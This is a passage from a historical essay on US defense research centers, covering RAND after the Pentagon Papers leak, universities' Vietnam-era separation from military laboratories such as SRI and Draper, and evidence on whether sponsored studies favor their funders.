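- RAND had never registered it there.
- Ellsberg had used it for 15 months with an old clearance and no need to know.
- RAND officials probably knew what he was doing and let him get away with it.

Robinson was defending his own inspectors, who could not inspect papers they did not know existed. The trial testimony supports him on registration, but it also shows that Halperin had asked that the papers not be registered. The third finding is weaker, because Ellsberg had a Defense Department contract on the lessons of Vietnam and was reading a history of how the United States got into the war. The last finding is by far the most serious, but Rowen's insistence shows only that he trusted Ellsberg, not that he knew about the copying.

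A federal grand jury in Los Angeles questioned Ellsberg's associates at RAND, according to Time's *Ellsberg*. The Nation's *The Secret Origins of the CIA's Torture Program and the Forgotten Man* reports that Russo refused to testify and spent 47 days in jail for contempt. The government prosecuted both men, but in May 1973 the judge dismissed all charges because of official misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The trial jury therefore never decided whether the copying was a crime, or how much RAND's carelessness mattered.

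### Rowen leaves and Rice takes over

Rowen announced his resignation in November 1971, five months after the first article. According to his obituary in a document collection at MuckRock, some of RAND's military clients and trustees were already unhappy with his emphasis on social policy, and the leak was "the final straw." In his short statement, he spoke of "maintaining vitality in institutions."

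The leak was a good reason in itself to remove Rowen as RAND's president, although the obituary makes it sound like a pretext for removing someone RAND's military clients disliked. Rowen had agreed to keep the history outside RAND's security system and had overcome the objections to Ellsberg's access. Even trustees who loved his work on cities would have had to ask whether the Pentagon could trust him with its secrets.

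His successor, Donald Rice, came from the White House budget office in 1972 and had earlier worked in McNamara's Pentagon. Rice kept the domestic research, and most of RAND's Health Insurance Experiment took place under him. He also rebuilt its position in defense, and in 1984 RAND gained research centers for the Army and the Secretary of Defense's office. Rice left in 1989 to become Secretary of the Air Force.

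### How much the leak changed

The timing only modestly supports the common claim that the leak pushed RAND toward domestic research. In 1967 the trustees had chosen Rowen to diversify RAND, and its work for New York City began the next year. Its war research was shrinking too, since RAND had closed its main Saigon office late in 1968.

The number of people at RAND working on Air Force projects fell by about 500 between 1963 and 1973. If the decline was steady, RAND lost about 400 of those positions before the leak and 100 after it. The decline was probably uneven, so the leak could have led RAND to lose considerably more than 100. But neither Minow nor the obituary names a contract that RAND lost because of the leak.

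MITRE, which had no leak like Ellsberg's, also diversified under the same limits on defense spending. By 1975 its share of nondefense work was only nine percentage points below RAND's. Even that difference may not have come from the leak, because RAND had started with broader interests and a president who wanted to study poverty.

The claim that RAND became more cautious is harder to test, because RAND was already nervous about public dissent before anyone knew about Ellsberg's copies. In October 1969, Ellsberg and five other RAND researchers wrote a letter to the press calling for the United States to leave Vietnam within a year. According to the historian Marilyn Young's review in the roundtable, some colleagues were furious. They compared RAND to a lawyer with a client to protect and accused the six of endangering its Air Force funding. In a reader comment on ChinaTalk, someone who says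 he signed the letter recalls that RAND's leaders pressed some of the dissenters to resign. A comment is weak evidence, but it fits the reaction Young describes.

The leak gave managers a much stronger reason to worry. They very likely became stricter about who could read secret documents, but that doesn't mean RAND softened its conclusions. Its researchers still annoyed the Air Force in the following years by promoting pilotless aircraft. The best evidence of self-censorship would be memos in which managers discouraged a study, but much of that evidence may be gone. Mai Elliott, who wrote RAND's commissioned history of its Vietnam work, found that RAND had destroyed much of its internal correspondence from the period while clearing out files.

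There is better evidence that the relationship recovered. The Pentagon gave RAND two more research centers in 1984, and a president put RAND's head in charge of the Air Force. Both would have been unlikely if the government still distrusted RAND. But the recovery took years, and nobody could have counted on it in 1971. Moise writes that the publicity "for a while seemed to threaten the very existence of RAND." The Air Force never again became as important to RAND as it had been in 1963, for reasons that mostly predate the leak.

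### An institution's independence and one man's dissent

RAND's independence let its researchers tell the government unwelcome things, and they did so on Vietnam. In December 1964 Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell told General William Westmoreland, the American commander, that the Viet Cong were committed fighters with real grievances, and that American firepower was driving peasants to join them. After they gave the same briefing at the Pentagon, Rowen, who was working there at the time, recalled telling his boss that the United States had signed up with "the side that's going to lose this war." His boss agreed, but the United States continued to fight.

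The safeguards worked in that case. Zasloff and Donnell reached their own conclusion and delivered it to the people in charge, who were free to ignore it. A long contract or a second client could have protected RAND from punishment for the briefing, but neither would have let the two researchers show voters their classified findings.

Researchers could criticize the war in public if they didn't reveal classified information. RAND itself published Ellsberg's *Some Lessons from Failure in Vietnam* (1969), which said that American officials persisted in "denying and disguising" their failures. But readers had to take his word for much of this, because the proof was in documents that only the government could declassify.

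The government could declassify quickly when it liked a conclusion. In April 1970 RAND issued a confidential report in which Stephen Hosmer predicted a massacre if the United States withdrew. Colleagues thought the reasoning was deeply flawed, but the Pentagon declassified the report within a month and gave it to the press. A commercial publisher soon agreed to print it as a book.

Ellsberg wrote in a eulogy for Russo, in *Nuclear Hero’s “Crime” Was Making Us Safer*, that Russo had exposed widespread torture by South Vietnamese forces in classified reports, and that RAND fired him for work of this kind. Ellsberg was a close friend of Russo's, and RAND may have had other reasons. Whatever the reason, Russo could not lawfully have shown those reports to a newspaper while they remained classified.

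Congress offered a partial way around this. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon history at a subcommittee hearing and put much of it in the record. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in such proceedings, but not an analyst who gives them the documents without permission.

RAND could not have defended Ellsberg's right to copy the history without endangering everyone else's access to secrets. Like other employees, he had signed a promise not to reveal classified information except as officials allowed, and the government shared its secrets with RAND because it expected the staff to keep that promise. Mel Gurtov, another of the six who signed the 1969 letter, said that RAND had tolerated dissent as long as it stayed "within the boundaries of secrecy and privacy." RAND had received the documents that turned some of its analysts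 against the war on the same conditions.

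## Universities as hosts, and why many cut their ties between 1967 and 1973

Universities that ran military research centers had to keep the government's secrets, but their professors and students expected to publish their findings. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, universities ran 10 of the Defense Department's 16 federally funded research centers in June 1968 and 2 of 10 in fiscal year 1995. The best-known separations between universities and their centers came during the Vietnam War.

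### What a university could add

A university should find it easier than a free-standing nonprofit to refuse a sponsor's demands. A nonprofit like Aerospace depends on one main customer, while a university also has income from tuition and gifts, which the Pentagon does not control. The university's trustees have an institution much larger than the laboratory to protect, and its reputation would suffer if the laboratory changed its findings to please a general. Universities also have a tradition of tenure, which protects professors with unpopular opinions from dismissal.

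Johns Hopkins and Rochester could both do without the contracts. Johns Hopkins refused when the Army wanted Ellis Johnson removed in 1961, and Rochester set its own terms before taking over the Center for Naval Analyses in 1967.

A university host usually did much less from day to day. The Office of Technology Assessment described Lincoln Laboratory, like many other university centers, as "effectively an independent organization." MIT set general policy, was responsible for the accounts and reviewed the laboratory's activities, but a Defense Department advisory group approved the research program each year. Interns, graduate students and visiting researchers from MIT made up less than 5 percent of the staff, so few people on campus had any direct knowledge of the work.

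The other protections were also weaker than they looked. Most people at these laboratories were not professors, so tenure did not cover them. MIT never took a fee for running Lincoln, which made it easier to give up the laboratory, but it held about $119 million in Defense Department contracts in 1968, more than any other university. A host that relies on the Pentagon for so much of its research has reason to avoid a dispute with it.

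### Secret work on an open campus

Some universities had doubts about this work long before the Vietnam War. The University of Chicago ran the Clinton Laboratories in Tennessee during the Second World War but thought managing nuclear production in peacetime was incompatible with its educational mission. It asked the government to relieve it of the job, and the Monsanto Chemical Company took over, according to Dale and Moy.

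The argument at Stanford began in May 1966, when the administration admitted that the Stanford Electronics Laboratories had been studying electronic communications and surveillance for the CIA for eight years. The laboratories also had secret contracts with the armed services. Fifty students and professors picketed the administration's offices, saying that secret research violated academic freedom. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes the dispute in detail.

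Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering school, replied that academic freedom included a professor's right to do secret research. He said Harvard publicly banned such work but allowed it through consulting jobs and joint programs with MIT. William Rambo, who ran the electronics laboratories, said nearly all of their faculty and a third of their students had security clearances anyway.

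Terman had a point about Harvard, but a professor's freedom to do secret work limits other people's ability to check that work. A colleague without a clearance can't repeat the experiment, and a student may not be able to show a thesis to a future employer. A Stanford committee studied the question for a year and reported in September 1967 that it had found little evidence of harm to academic values. It also defended letting students work on secret projects, because it thought a ban would be paternalistic.

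Some protesters also thought a university should not lend its name to the war, an objection that publishing all the research would not have answered. They objected because a famous university makes military research more respectable and helps recruit scientists for it, whatever its trustees think of the policy. An MIT committee formed in 1986 later made part of this argument in an official report, writing that accepting the Defense Department's support "may imply support of DOD national policies," according to MIT News.

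### How the separations compared

The main disputes ended differently, although the protesters' demands were similar.

| University and laboratory | Protesters' demand | University's decision | What became of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton and Columbia: Institute for Defense Analyses | End the universities' ties to it | Gave up institutional membership in 1968 | Continued as a nonprofit with individual trustees |
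| Stanford: Stanford Research Institute | End secret, chemical warfare and counterinsurgency research | Sold it in 1970 without restrictions | Became an independent nonprofit and kept its military work |
| MIT: Instrumentation Laboratory | End weapons research | Announced in 1970 that it would give the laboratory up | Became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973 |
| MIT: Lincoln Laboratory | End weapons research | Kept it | Still belongs to MIT |

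The Institute for Defense Analyses was the easiest center for universities to leave because it was a separate corporation. By the mid-1960s a dozen universities belonged to it and helped choose its trustees. Its division in Princeton did mathematical research for the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers. In the fall of 1967 the radical group Students for a Democratic Society (SDS) organized protests to make Princeton cut its ties to the institute. The institute was also an issue in the eight-day student revolt at Columbia the following spring and in protests at the University of Michigan.

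The universities withdrew as members in 1968, and individual trustees took over their role. The institute kept its sponsor and its contracts, and the mathematicians stayed in Princeton. The universities had endorsed the institute and given it some help with recruiting, so their withdrawal ended the endorsement but had little effect on the research.

American University in Washington had a closer connection to its center. In 1957 it began hosting the Army's Special Operations Research Office, which studied guerrilla warfare and was later renamed the Center for Research in Social Systems. By the late 1960s professors had turned against the center and students were protesting. The Army was also losing interest. It cut the center's budget, which forced a large reduction in staff, and eventually ended its support. Because the center had lost support both on campus and in the Army, it is hard to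 say how much the protests mattered.

Cornell sold its aeronautical laboratory in Buffalo to commercial owners in 1972, and it became the Calspan Corporation. Such a sale separates a university from military research, but it gives the researchers shareholders to satisfy. The Air Force had set up the Aerospace Corporation to avoid that kind of pressure.

### Stanford sells its institute

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was never a federally funded research center, but it did much the same work and was larger than most of them. Stanford founded it in 1946 to do research for businesses in the western United States and to support the university's educational purposes. Commercial clients did not bring in enough money, and Stanford had to advance SRI about $600,000. A new director then sought military contracts. By 1965 government work made up 82 percent of SRI's revenue, and more than three-quarters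 of that was military.

By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with about 1,000 professors at Stanford. Its projects covered chemical weapons, land reform in Vietnam and surveillance of insurgents in Thailand. Stanford's trustees controlled SRI but had let it become a large military contractor without much public discussion, which suggests that the university didn't supervise it closely.

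In April 1967 SDS marched on SRI's headquarters and nailed its demands to the president's door. It wanted an end to war research, publication of all contracts and the resignation of three trustees with ties to military industry. Stanford later appointed professors and students to a committee on its relationship with SRI, which split three ways in April 1969:

- Most members wanted to sell SRI to itself, with a binding promise not to do research on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" subjects.
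- Some thought such promises too vague to enforce. They preferred to get the best price and spend the money on something useful.
- A minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI and change its work. They included the students Bauer and Cleaver, who wrote their own report.

The minority understood best that if Stanford sold SRI without conditions, the same people could continue the same projects and the university would have no further say. But their plan needed trustees willing to run a large contract business against its employees' wishes. In a poll, SRI's staff showed little sympathy for any restrictions and considerable support for leaving Stanford.

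Starting on April 9, students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and printed exposés on its presses. The dean of engineering said his school would take no more secret contracts. On April 24 the faculty senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research on campus.

Stanford's trustees voted on May 13 to sell SRI without restrictions. They argued that restrictions would cripple a first-rate research organization, and that absorbing SRI would turn Stanford into a contract research business on a scale out of place at a good university. In January 1970 they presented terms under which SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, reaching that total would have taken about 43 years.

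Stanford no longer controlled how SRI grew, but the payments gave it a financial interest in that growth. If SRI won more military contracts, Stanford would get its money sooner.

The campus ban moved some secret work to SRI, too. When Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed, 25 of its staff left for SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts and another $300,000 in overhead, the charge that pays for a host's buildings and administration. Even practical ties took time to end. In July 1970, SRI gave notice that it would close its account at Stanford's computer center the following February. Just before the account closed, protesters accused SRI of using the center for war research, in an open letter listed in A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*.

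### MIT keeps one laboratory and gives up the other

MIT had two large military laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory, run by the engineer Charles Stark Draper near the campus in Cambridge, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for missiles, including the Navy's Poseidon, which could carry several warheads to different targets. Lincoln Laboratory, at an Air Force base in Lexington about a dozen miles away, worked on radar, communications and air defense.

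In 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel led by William Pounds, the dean of the management school. He asked it to judge what the laboratories meant for MIT's education and research and for "its responsibility for service to the nation," according to an archive record at the American Institute of Physics. Most of the panel wanted MIT to keep both laboratories, steer them toward more civilian work, and have a standing committee screen new projects.

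The case for keeping the laboratories was that the government would want missile guidance whether or not MIT was involved. If MIT remained in charge, its professors could question the projects and put some of the laboratory's engineers to work on civilian problems. Another argument was that MIT owed the country something in return for decades of public money. The linguist Noam Chomsky, a member of the panel and a leading opponent of the war, also wanted the laboratories to stay on campus, because he thought weapons research should be visible to the people who objected to it.

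Screening the projects would have been difficult. Time's *Universities* reported that the whole panel agreed that Poseidon, which had gone beyond basic research, did not belong in a university laboratory. The panel split over vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority defended this work because such aircraft might carry passengers between cities and were still far from production. Chomsky argued that governments would mainly use them to put down rebellions.

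Both predictions were reasonable, and a committee could not have settled the matter by asking the engineers. Stanford graduate students compared about a hundred defense contracts with the professors' descriptions of the work. They found that professors described broad scientific questions, while Pentagon officials described specific military uses for the same projects. The Army's chief scientist told the students that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder."

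MIT tried the panel's approach at the Instrumentation Laboratory only briefly. In October 1969 the executive committee of MIT's governing board barred the laboratory from military research. On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would transfer the laboratory to corporate owners, according to the Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* (1970). He said the decision was based heavily on the October order. The order probably led to the transfer for financial reasons, because a laboratory that specialized in missile guidance had few other customers as large as the military.

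The separation took three more years. MIT's annual report for 1970–71 still listed the laboratory, by then named after Draper, under the vice president for research. In 1973 the laboratory became an independent nonprofit, and it later designed the guidance system for Trident, Poseidon's successor.

Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, explained that Lincoln could stay because its work was "not so close to the hardware." His explanation has some merit, since a study of how radar signals behave has more uses than a missile part. But Lincoln also worked on ballistic missile defense, and it had designed the SAGE air defense network. Its distance from campus probably mattered too, because students could ignore it more easily than a laboratory nearby.

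The 1986 committee found that the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles, paid for a minor part of the research on campus but a major part of Lincoln's program. It also endorsed the Pounds panel's view of MIT's purposes. *In the Public Interest* (2002), by MIT's committee on scientific information, again recommended keeping classified research off campus. MIT had settled on doing open research in Cambridge and classified research in Lexington.

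### The bombing at Wisconsin

On August 24, 1970, antiwar radicals bombed the building that housed the Army Mathematics Center at the University of Wisconsin. In a letter to the press, they called the center "a vital cog in the machinery of U.S. imperialism." The explosion destroyed a wing, injured three people and killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who did not work for the center.

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Army's mathematics center at the University of Wisconsin was probably one of the least important defense centers. It did basic mathematics, trained people in applied mathematics and put military mathematicians in touch with civilian ones. After the bombing, which killed a man, the center lost its place on the government's list of federally funded research centers, but it continued to operate at Wisconsin with Army support.

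### What the count leaves out

The fall from 10 university-run centers to 2 is a poor measure of how many universities gave up military research, because some centers left the list but stayed at their universities. These included the Wisconsin center, the two Applied Physics Laboratories (one of them at Johns Hopkins), and Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory. The Navy withdrew the three laboratories' special status between 1975 and 1977 but kept giving them contracts.

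The count also misses most of the famous separations. SRI was never on the list, and the Institute for Defense Analyses was listed as a nonprofit. The Instrumentation Laboratory seems to have dropped off before 1968, since the Office of Technology Assessment marks it only with the older label, federal contract research center. Rochester kept the Center for Naval Analyses until 1983, despite several demonstrations. The two university centers left in 1995 were Lincoln, which predated the protests, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which opened in 1984.

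Pressure to separate universities from the military came from the services and Congress as well as from students. The services complained that many centers were too academic, and campus protest made them wary of university hosts, as Dale and Moy point out. In 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield persuaded Congress to bar the Defense Department from funding research without a specific military purpose. Congress dropped the rule a year later, but Pentagon officials kept following it. By 1975 the department's spending on basic research at universities had fallen to 45 percent of its 1967 level, and much of the money had moved to the National Science Foundation.

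The cuts therefore hit open research on campus harder than they hit the secret laboratories, which had been the protesters' main target.

### The research continued with one fewer check

Weapons research mostly continued under new owners. In the early 1970s SRI had a staff of 2,600 and $70 million in annual revenue, according to Time's *Science*, and still did highly classified military work. Its revenue had been $64 million in 1968, so it had roughly kept its size, though prices had risen by about a fifth. Draper kept its main specialty. Lincoln now has about 4,500 employees and a budget of about $1 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*.

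The protesters got classified research off Stanford's campus and the university's name off studies of how to fight insurgents in Thailand. Someone who objected mainly to the university's complicity could reasonably count this as success, but not someone who wanted the studies to stop, because they continued elsewhere.

Whether the country lost a useful check on weapons research depends on how well the universities had been using their power over the laboratories. Stanford had hardly used its power over SRI before the protests. At MIT, a panel of the university's own people examined particular weapons in 1969 and agreed that work on Poseidon should end. MIT no longer had that power over Draper after 1973. But a university that tells its laboratory to refuse its main customer's money may soon lose the laboratory, so this kind of check is hard to use more than once.

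Secrecy also limited MIT's oversight of Lincoln. In 1998 two Lincoln researchers joined a five-member team that reviewed disputed claims about a missile defense sensor, as MIT (2006) describes. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor, later accused the team of covering up serious flaws. MIT wanted to investigate, but for several years the Defense Department would not let MIT's investigators see the classified evidence, even though the university had formal authority over the two researchers.

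University faculties sometimes forced a separation long after the Vietnam War. In 1984 the California Institute of Technology gave up the Army's Arroyo Center at the urging of its professors, and the center moved to RAND. RAND and the Army agreed that the old research agenda had not fully matched the Army's needs, so they wrote a new one and chose a new director. Only 13 employees moved with the center. Some of the change reflected a shift from technical subjects to policy, but the Army also used the move to get research closer to what it wanted.

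## Do the centers' findings lean toward their sponsors?

When the Arroyo Center moved to RAND in 1984, the Army got research closer to what it wanted. RAND may have studied more useful questions or given more agreeable answers, and outsiders have trouble telling which.

A center leans toward its sponsor if its findings please the sponsor more often than the evidence justifies. The sponsor is sometimes right, so counting those findings isn't enough to show a lean. For example, the Air Force's pilots had good reason to reject RAND's plan for a huge fleet of cheap bombers, so a second study supporting their view would not necessarily have been biased.

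### What would count as evidence

Researchers could look for bias in at least four ways, each with a weakness:

- They can compare studies of the same question that different agencies paid for. But two centers rarely study the same question with the same assumptions.
- They can check forecasts against what happened. Honest forecasters make mistakes in both directions, so it would be suspicious if a center's cost estimates were nearly always too low for its sponsor's favorite weapons. But many defense forecasts concern wars that never took place.
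- They can compare drafts with final reports and find out who asked for the changes. But reviewers also correct real mistakes, and an analyst who expects trouble may soften the first draft.
- They can interview analysts in confidence. This is probably the best way to learn about self-censorship, but it relies on people's memory and honesty.

No well-known study has measured whether the centers' findings favor their sponsors, and GAO's 1996 audit did not try to. The available evidence comes from research on similar institutions and a few well-documented disputes.

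### Studies that nobody commissions or publishes

Even a complete count of published studies would be misleading. Suppose a center and its sponsor consider 100 possible studies, and honest research would support the sponsor's position in 50 of them and undermine it in the other 50. Officials can often guess the result in advance, so they commission 40 of the first group and only 20 of the second. Two-thirds of the finished studies will then support the sponsor, even though no researcher has altered a finding. If the sponsor also withholds half of the 20 unfavorable studies, 40 of the 50 published ones, or 80 percent, will support it.

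A count of those 50 studies would correctly show that the published record leans toward the sponsor, but it would not be evidence that the analysts were dishonest. Stronger protection for analysts would not address the missing studies, though money for research that the center chooses itself might help.

A count based on public reports can also make a center look more timid than it is, because officials may withhold its most candid advice. Until 2008, for example, such a count would have missed RAND's criticism of the planning for postwar Iraq.

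### Why drug trials are an imperfect guide

Medical researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship more directly by comparing many trials of similar drugs, some paid for by the manufacturer and some not. They have repeatedly found that company-funded trials are more likely to favor the company's product. This matters for the centers because it shows that a funder's interests can affect research even when researchers follow strict procedures.

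But the size of the sponsorship effect in medicine is a poor estimate for RAND or Aerospace. A drug company nearly always wants results that favor the drug it sells, while the Air Force usually wants to know whether its rocket will fail. The Pentagon also contains rival offices, so a finding that hurts one may help another. And there are seldom many defense studies that address the same question and measure the same outcome.

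The effect could still be as large or larger at the centers. Companies often have to register drug trials publicly before they begin, which makes a missing result easier to notice, but there is no public register of classified war games.

### What nuclear policy analysts said about their funders

The closest systematic research is on think tanks in general. In *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas examined the funding of 45 top-ranked foreign affairs and national security institutions. All 45 acknowledged receiving money from nuclear weapons contractors, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence for their security, or both.

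That figure shows how common the money is but not what effect it has, because every think tank in the sample received some. Most did not disclose exactly how much they received, so it would be hard to compare those that depended heavily on the money with those that received little.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed analysts and grant managers. They found that outright censorship was rare, though one analyst said a whole project had ended after a major funder intervened. Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) describes another case, in which a former employee said his think tank went bankrupt when a government abruptly stopped funding it. He was certain the government had done so for political reasons.

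Self-censorship was much more common. Most of the analysts admitted to avoiding certain topics or adjusting their arguments to keep from offending funders. (A critic of think tank funding, writing in Responsible Statecraft, put the share at "nearly all.") A grant manager for a company that helps make nuclear weapon systems said the company hoped recipients would think twice before saying anything that might hurt it. The manager had little interest in the research itself: "If I wanted substantial, solid analysis, I would go elsewhere."

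Egeland and Pelopidas thought funders had the most influence through their choice of which institutions and questions to support. They were mainly concerned with the overall mix of analysis, and did not claim that every expert with such funding did poor or biased work. They even thought close relations with a government could sometimes improve the analysis.

The interviews are good evidence that these pressures exist, but they can't show how many findings changed. People who worry about censorship may be more willing to give an interview about it.

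The results also apply only partly to federal research centers. A think tank that lives on grants may have to please a funder every year, while a center can have an agreement for up to five years, so its analysts should have somewhat less to fear from any one report. But a center usually has fewer funders to choose from. The results about funders' influence over research questions probably apply best to centers, since the Air Force approves Project AIR FORCE's research plan.

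*Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate* (Freeman, 2023) had a similar limit. It reported a "clear correlation" between think tanks' arms industry funding and their support for policies that would benefit the industry, but did not try to establish that the money was the cause. Arms makers may give to people who already agree with them. Researchers who traced nuclear industry money likewise wrote in Responsible Statecraft (2021) that they did not know how the millions had influenced the think tanks' work.

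### Two studies of the war on cocaine

In the 1990s, two operators of federal research centers studied nearly the same question for different agencies. Both estimated the cost of reducing American cocaine consumption by 1 percent, according to the National Academies. RAND worked for the White House drug policy office and the Army, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) worked for a Pentagon office responsible for drug enforcement.

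RAND's study, finished in 1994, used a model of the cocaine market to compare four strategies, as described in the National Research Council's *Assessment of Two Cost-Effectiveness Studies on Cocaine Control Policy* (1999). RAND also estimated the cost of reducing the number of users by 1 percent. Drug War Facts' *Effect of Control Programs on the Number of Cocaine Users* reproduces the results:

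| Strategy | Cost (millions of dollars) | Compared with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Control in the countries that grow coca | 2,062 | 13.3 times |
| Interdiction (stopping shipments on the way) | 964 | 6.2 times |
| Enforcement inside the United States | 675 | 4.4 times |
| Treatment of heavy users | 155 | 1.0 |

IDA's 1997 study covered only interdiction. Its researchers compared the dates of interdiction campaigns with changes in cocaine prices, on the theory that a successful campaign makes the drug scarcer and more expensive. They judged interdiction much more favorably than RAND had.

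This could be sponsor bias, since the Pentagon office had a stake in interdiction and the White House under President Clinton wanted to spend more on treatment. But a House subcommittee complained that the administration had changed its strategy because of RAND's study. If the subcommittee was right, the study influenced the sponsor's opinion rather than reflecting it.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found serious faults in both studies. It concluded that RAND's findings were not "a persuasive basis for the formation of cocaine control policy." RAND's *Response to the National Research Council's Assessment of RAND's "Controlling Cocaine" Study* (Caulkins, Chiesa and Everingham, 2000) argued that most of the criticisms came from misunderstanding RAND's model or made little difference to the results.

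The National Research Council was harsher about the IDA study. The IDA researchers had assumed that interdiction caused every departure from a smooth decline in cocaine prices. The council thought this assumption "too fragile to support the study's conclusions," and repeated that judgment in *Informing America's Policy on Illegal Drugs* (2001).

Biased researchers could have produced this pattern, but so could honest ones who used different methods. With only one study for each set of sponsors, nobody can separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the method. A better test would have RAND and IDA each do the study for both sets of sponsors, using the same data.

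### Leon Gouré and the Viet Cong interviews

RAND's interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors come closer to such a test, because several researchers worked from the same kind of material for the same sponsors. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, who started the project, warned officials that American firepower was winning recruits for the Viet Cong. Leon Gouré, a RAND specialist on the Soviet Union, then took over the interviews and reported nearly the opposite, that bombing and shelling were wearing down the enemy's morale. His conclusion pleased the Air Force, which was doing much of the bombing.

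Some of Gouré's colleagues disagreed with him. Konrad Kellen, whom RAND brought in later, read the interviews and thought the enemy was holding together well. Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965* reproduces Kellen's interview with RAND's historian Mai Elliott, in which he recalled that Gouré struck him as "extremely partisan" in favor of South Vietnam. Kellen was hardly neutral either, since he and Daniel Ellsberg later signed the 1969 letter calling for withdrawal.

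*Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study* (Gouré, Russo and Scott, 1966) pleased the Air Force, but the Air Force did not pay for it. A library record shows that Gouré and his co-authors prepared it for the Defense Secretary's international security office and the Advanced Research Projects Agency. Gouré may still have wanted to help the Air Force, RAND's most important client. But the same two offices also paid for the interviews behind Zasloff and Donnell's pessimistic briefing, so their money alone can't explain his conclusion. His co-author Anthony Russo later helped Ellsberg copy the Pentagon Papers.

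RAND's choice of Gouré may have mattered more than any pressure on him. A manager can change a project's conclusions by replacing a pessimist with an optimist, without editing any drafts. We can't tell from Gouré's reports whether RAND's managers chose him for that reason.

The subject also left plenty of room for opinion. *RAND in Southeast Asia*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Elliott's history, points out that much of RAND's early work for the Air Force was technical and mathematical. Engineers can settle a disagreement about a bomber's range by checking the calculation, but there may be no such check on how to read an interview with a frightened prisoner, who may have told his captors what he thought they wanted to hear.

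Later research suggests that Gouré was wrong about the effects of bombing. Naked Capitalism's *More Bombs, More Shells, More Napalm* (2016) describes how researchers studied this using an accident of Air Force planning. A computer gave each South Vietnamese hamlet a security score between 1 and 5, but planners saw only the score rounded to the nearest whole number. Two almost equally secure hamlets could therefore get different rounded scores.

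Hamlets whose scores the computer had narrowly rounded down were much more likely to be bombed than those whose scores it had narrowly rounded up. Since the two groups were otherwise similar, the researchers could attribute later differences to the bombing. They found that bombing led more Vietnamese to take part in Viet Cong activities and increased Viet Cong attacks, roughly as Zasloff and Donnell had warned.

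The comparison is convincing for the hamlets it covers, but it concerns a later stage of the war than Gouré's interviews. It also deals more with villagers' behavior than with soldiers' morale, and bombing could have discouraged Viet Cong units while creating new recruits. Even if Gouré was wrong, he may have believed what he wrote. One mistaken forecast is weak evidence of bias, although a series of mistakes that all favored air power would be much stronger evidence.

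### Dennis Blair and the F-22

The case of Admiral Dennis Blair, the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), is better documented because government investigators questioned the people involved under oath. From 2002 until July 2006, Blair also sat on the board of EDO, which made missile launchers for the F-22 fighter. While he held both posts, IDA completed two studies of the F-22: a cost estimate in August 2005 and an analysis in May 2006 of a plan to buy 60 of the aircraft under a three-year contract.

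The Washington Post reported the connection in July 2006, and three senators asked for an investigation. Blair owned 1,787 shares of EDO and had options on 30,000 more, according to *Preying On The Taxpayer*, a report by the watchdog group POGO. EDO was a minor supplier, since the launchers accounted for less than half of 1 percent of the F-22's purchase cost, but a larger or longer F-22 program would still have benefited the company.

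*Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006), by the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General, concluded that Blair had broken IDA's rules by failing to withdraw from all work on the F-22, but that this had no effect on either study. Blair had attended three meetings of a review group for the cost estimate, where the analysts remembered him saying nothing of substance. For the study of the three-year contract, he signed the order for the work, received progress reports and read the finished version.

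The investigators interviewed six IDA analysts who had worked on both studies. All six said that Blair had not been involved in the contract analysis, that no one had changed its results, and that the savings in the final report matched the figures in their working papers. Their account is close to what a test for bias would require, which is a comparison of drafts with final texts, but the analysts were vouching for their own work and employer.

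The inquiry became harder to avoid after the Post reported Blair as saying that he had been heavily involved in the study of the contract and had led the committee that approved it. He later testified that he had confused the two studies and misremembered his role. The analysts' accounts support his testimony.

IDA had plenty of rules on conflicts of interest. Blair had given up a position with Raytheon when he became president, agreed with trustees to stay out of matters involving EDO, and listed his EDO board seat on his disclosure form every year. But when the F-22 cost estimate came up, he decided by himself that EDO's connection to it was too small and indirect to matter, and IDA's oversight was too weak to catch the mistake. Blair resigned from EDO's board that July and left IDA in September.

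The investigators' timeline also raises the question of IDA's independence from its sponsor, not only from sellers. The Pentagon formally decided on the three-year purchase on December 20, 2005. It asked IDA to analyze the savings on January 26, 2006, and IDA delivered its report on May 15. The next day the Air Force sent Congress its justification, relying entirely on IDA to show that the contract would bring the "substantial savings" the law required.

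The analysts therefore knew that the Pentagon had already made its decision and needed support for it, which is an uncomfortable position even if nobody applies pressure. But Richard Nelson, an IDA researcher, told senators that the Air Force had overestimated the savings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stepping Down Anyway*. IDA's own estimate was at least $225 million, or about 2.5 percent.

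Supporters of the purchase could still use the study. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, told Senate offices by email that IDA had found the contract would meet all the legal requirements. POGO thought this claim came from a misreading of the report. An adviser's honest estimate can still help win support for a decision, because officials and companies choose which parts to quote.

### The briefing about the F-35

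*Air Combat Past, Present and Future* (Stillion and Perdue, 2008), an August 2008 RAND briefing on a possible air war between the United States and China over Taiwan, argued that better American aircraft might not make up for China's much larger numbers. China had 27 air bases within 500 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, and the US Air Force had one. If missiles or politics kept American fighters out of Japan and South Korea, F-22s from Guam could fly about 138 sorties a day against more than 1,300 Chinese sorties.

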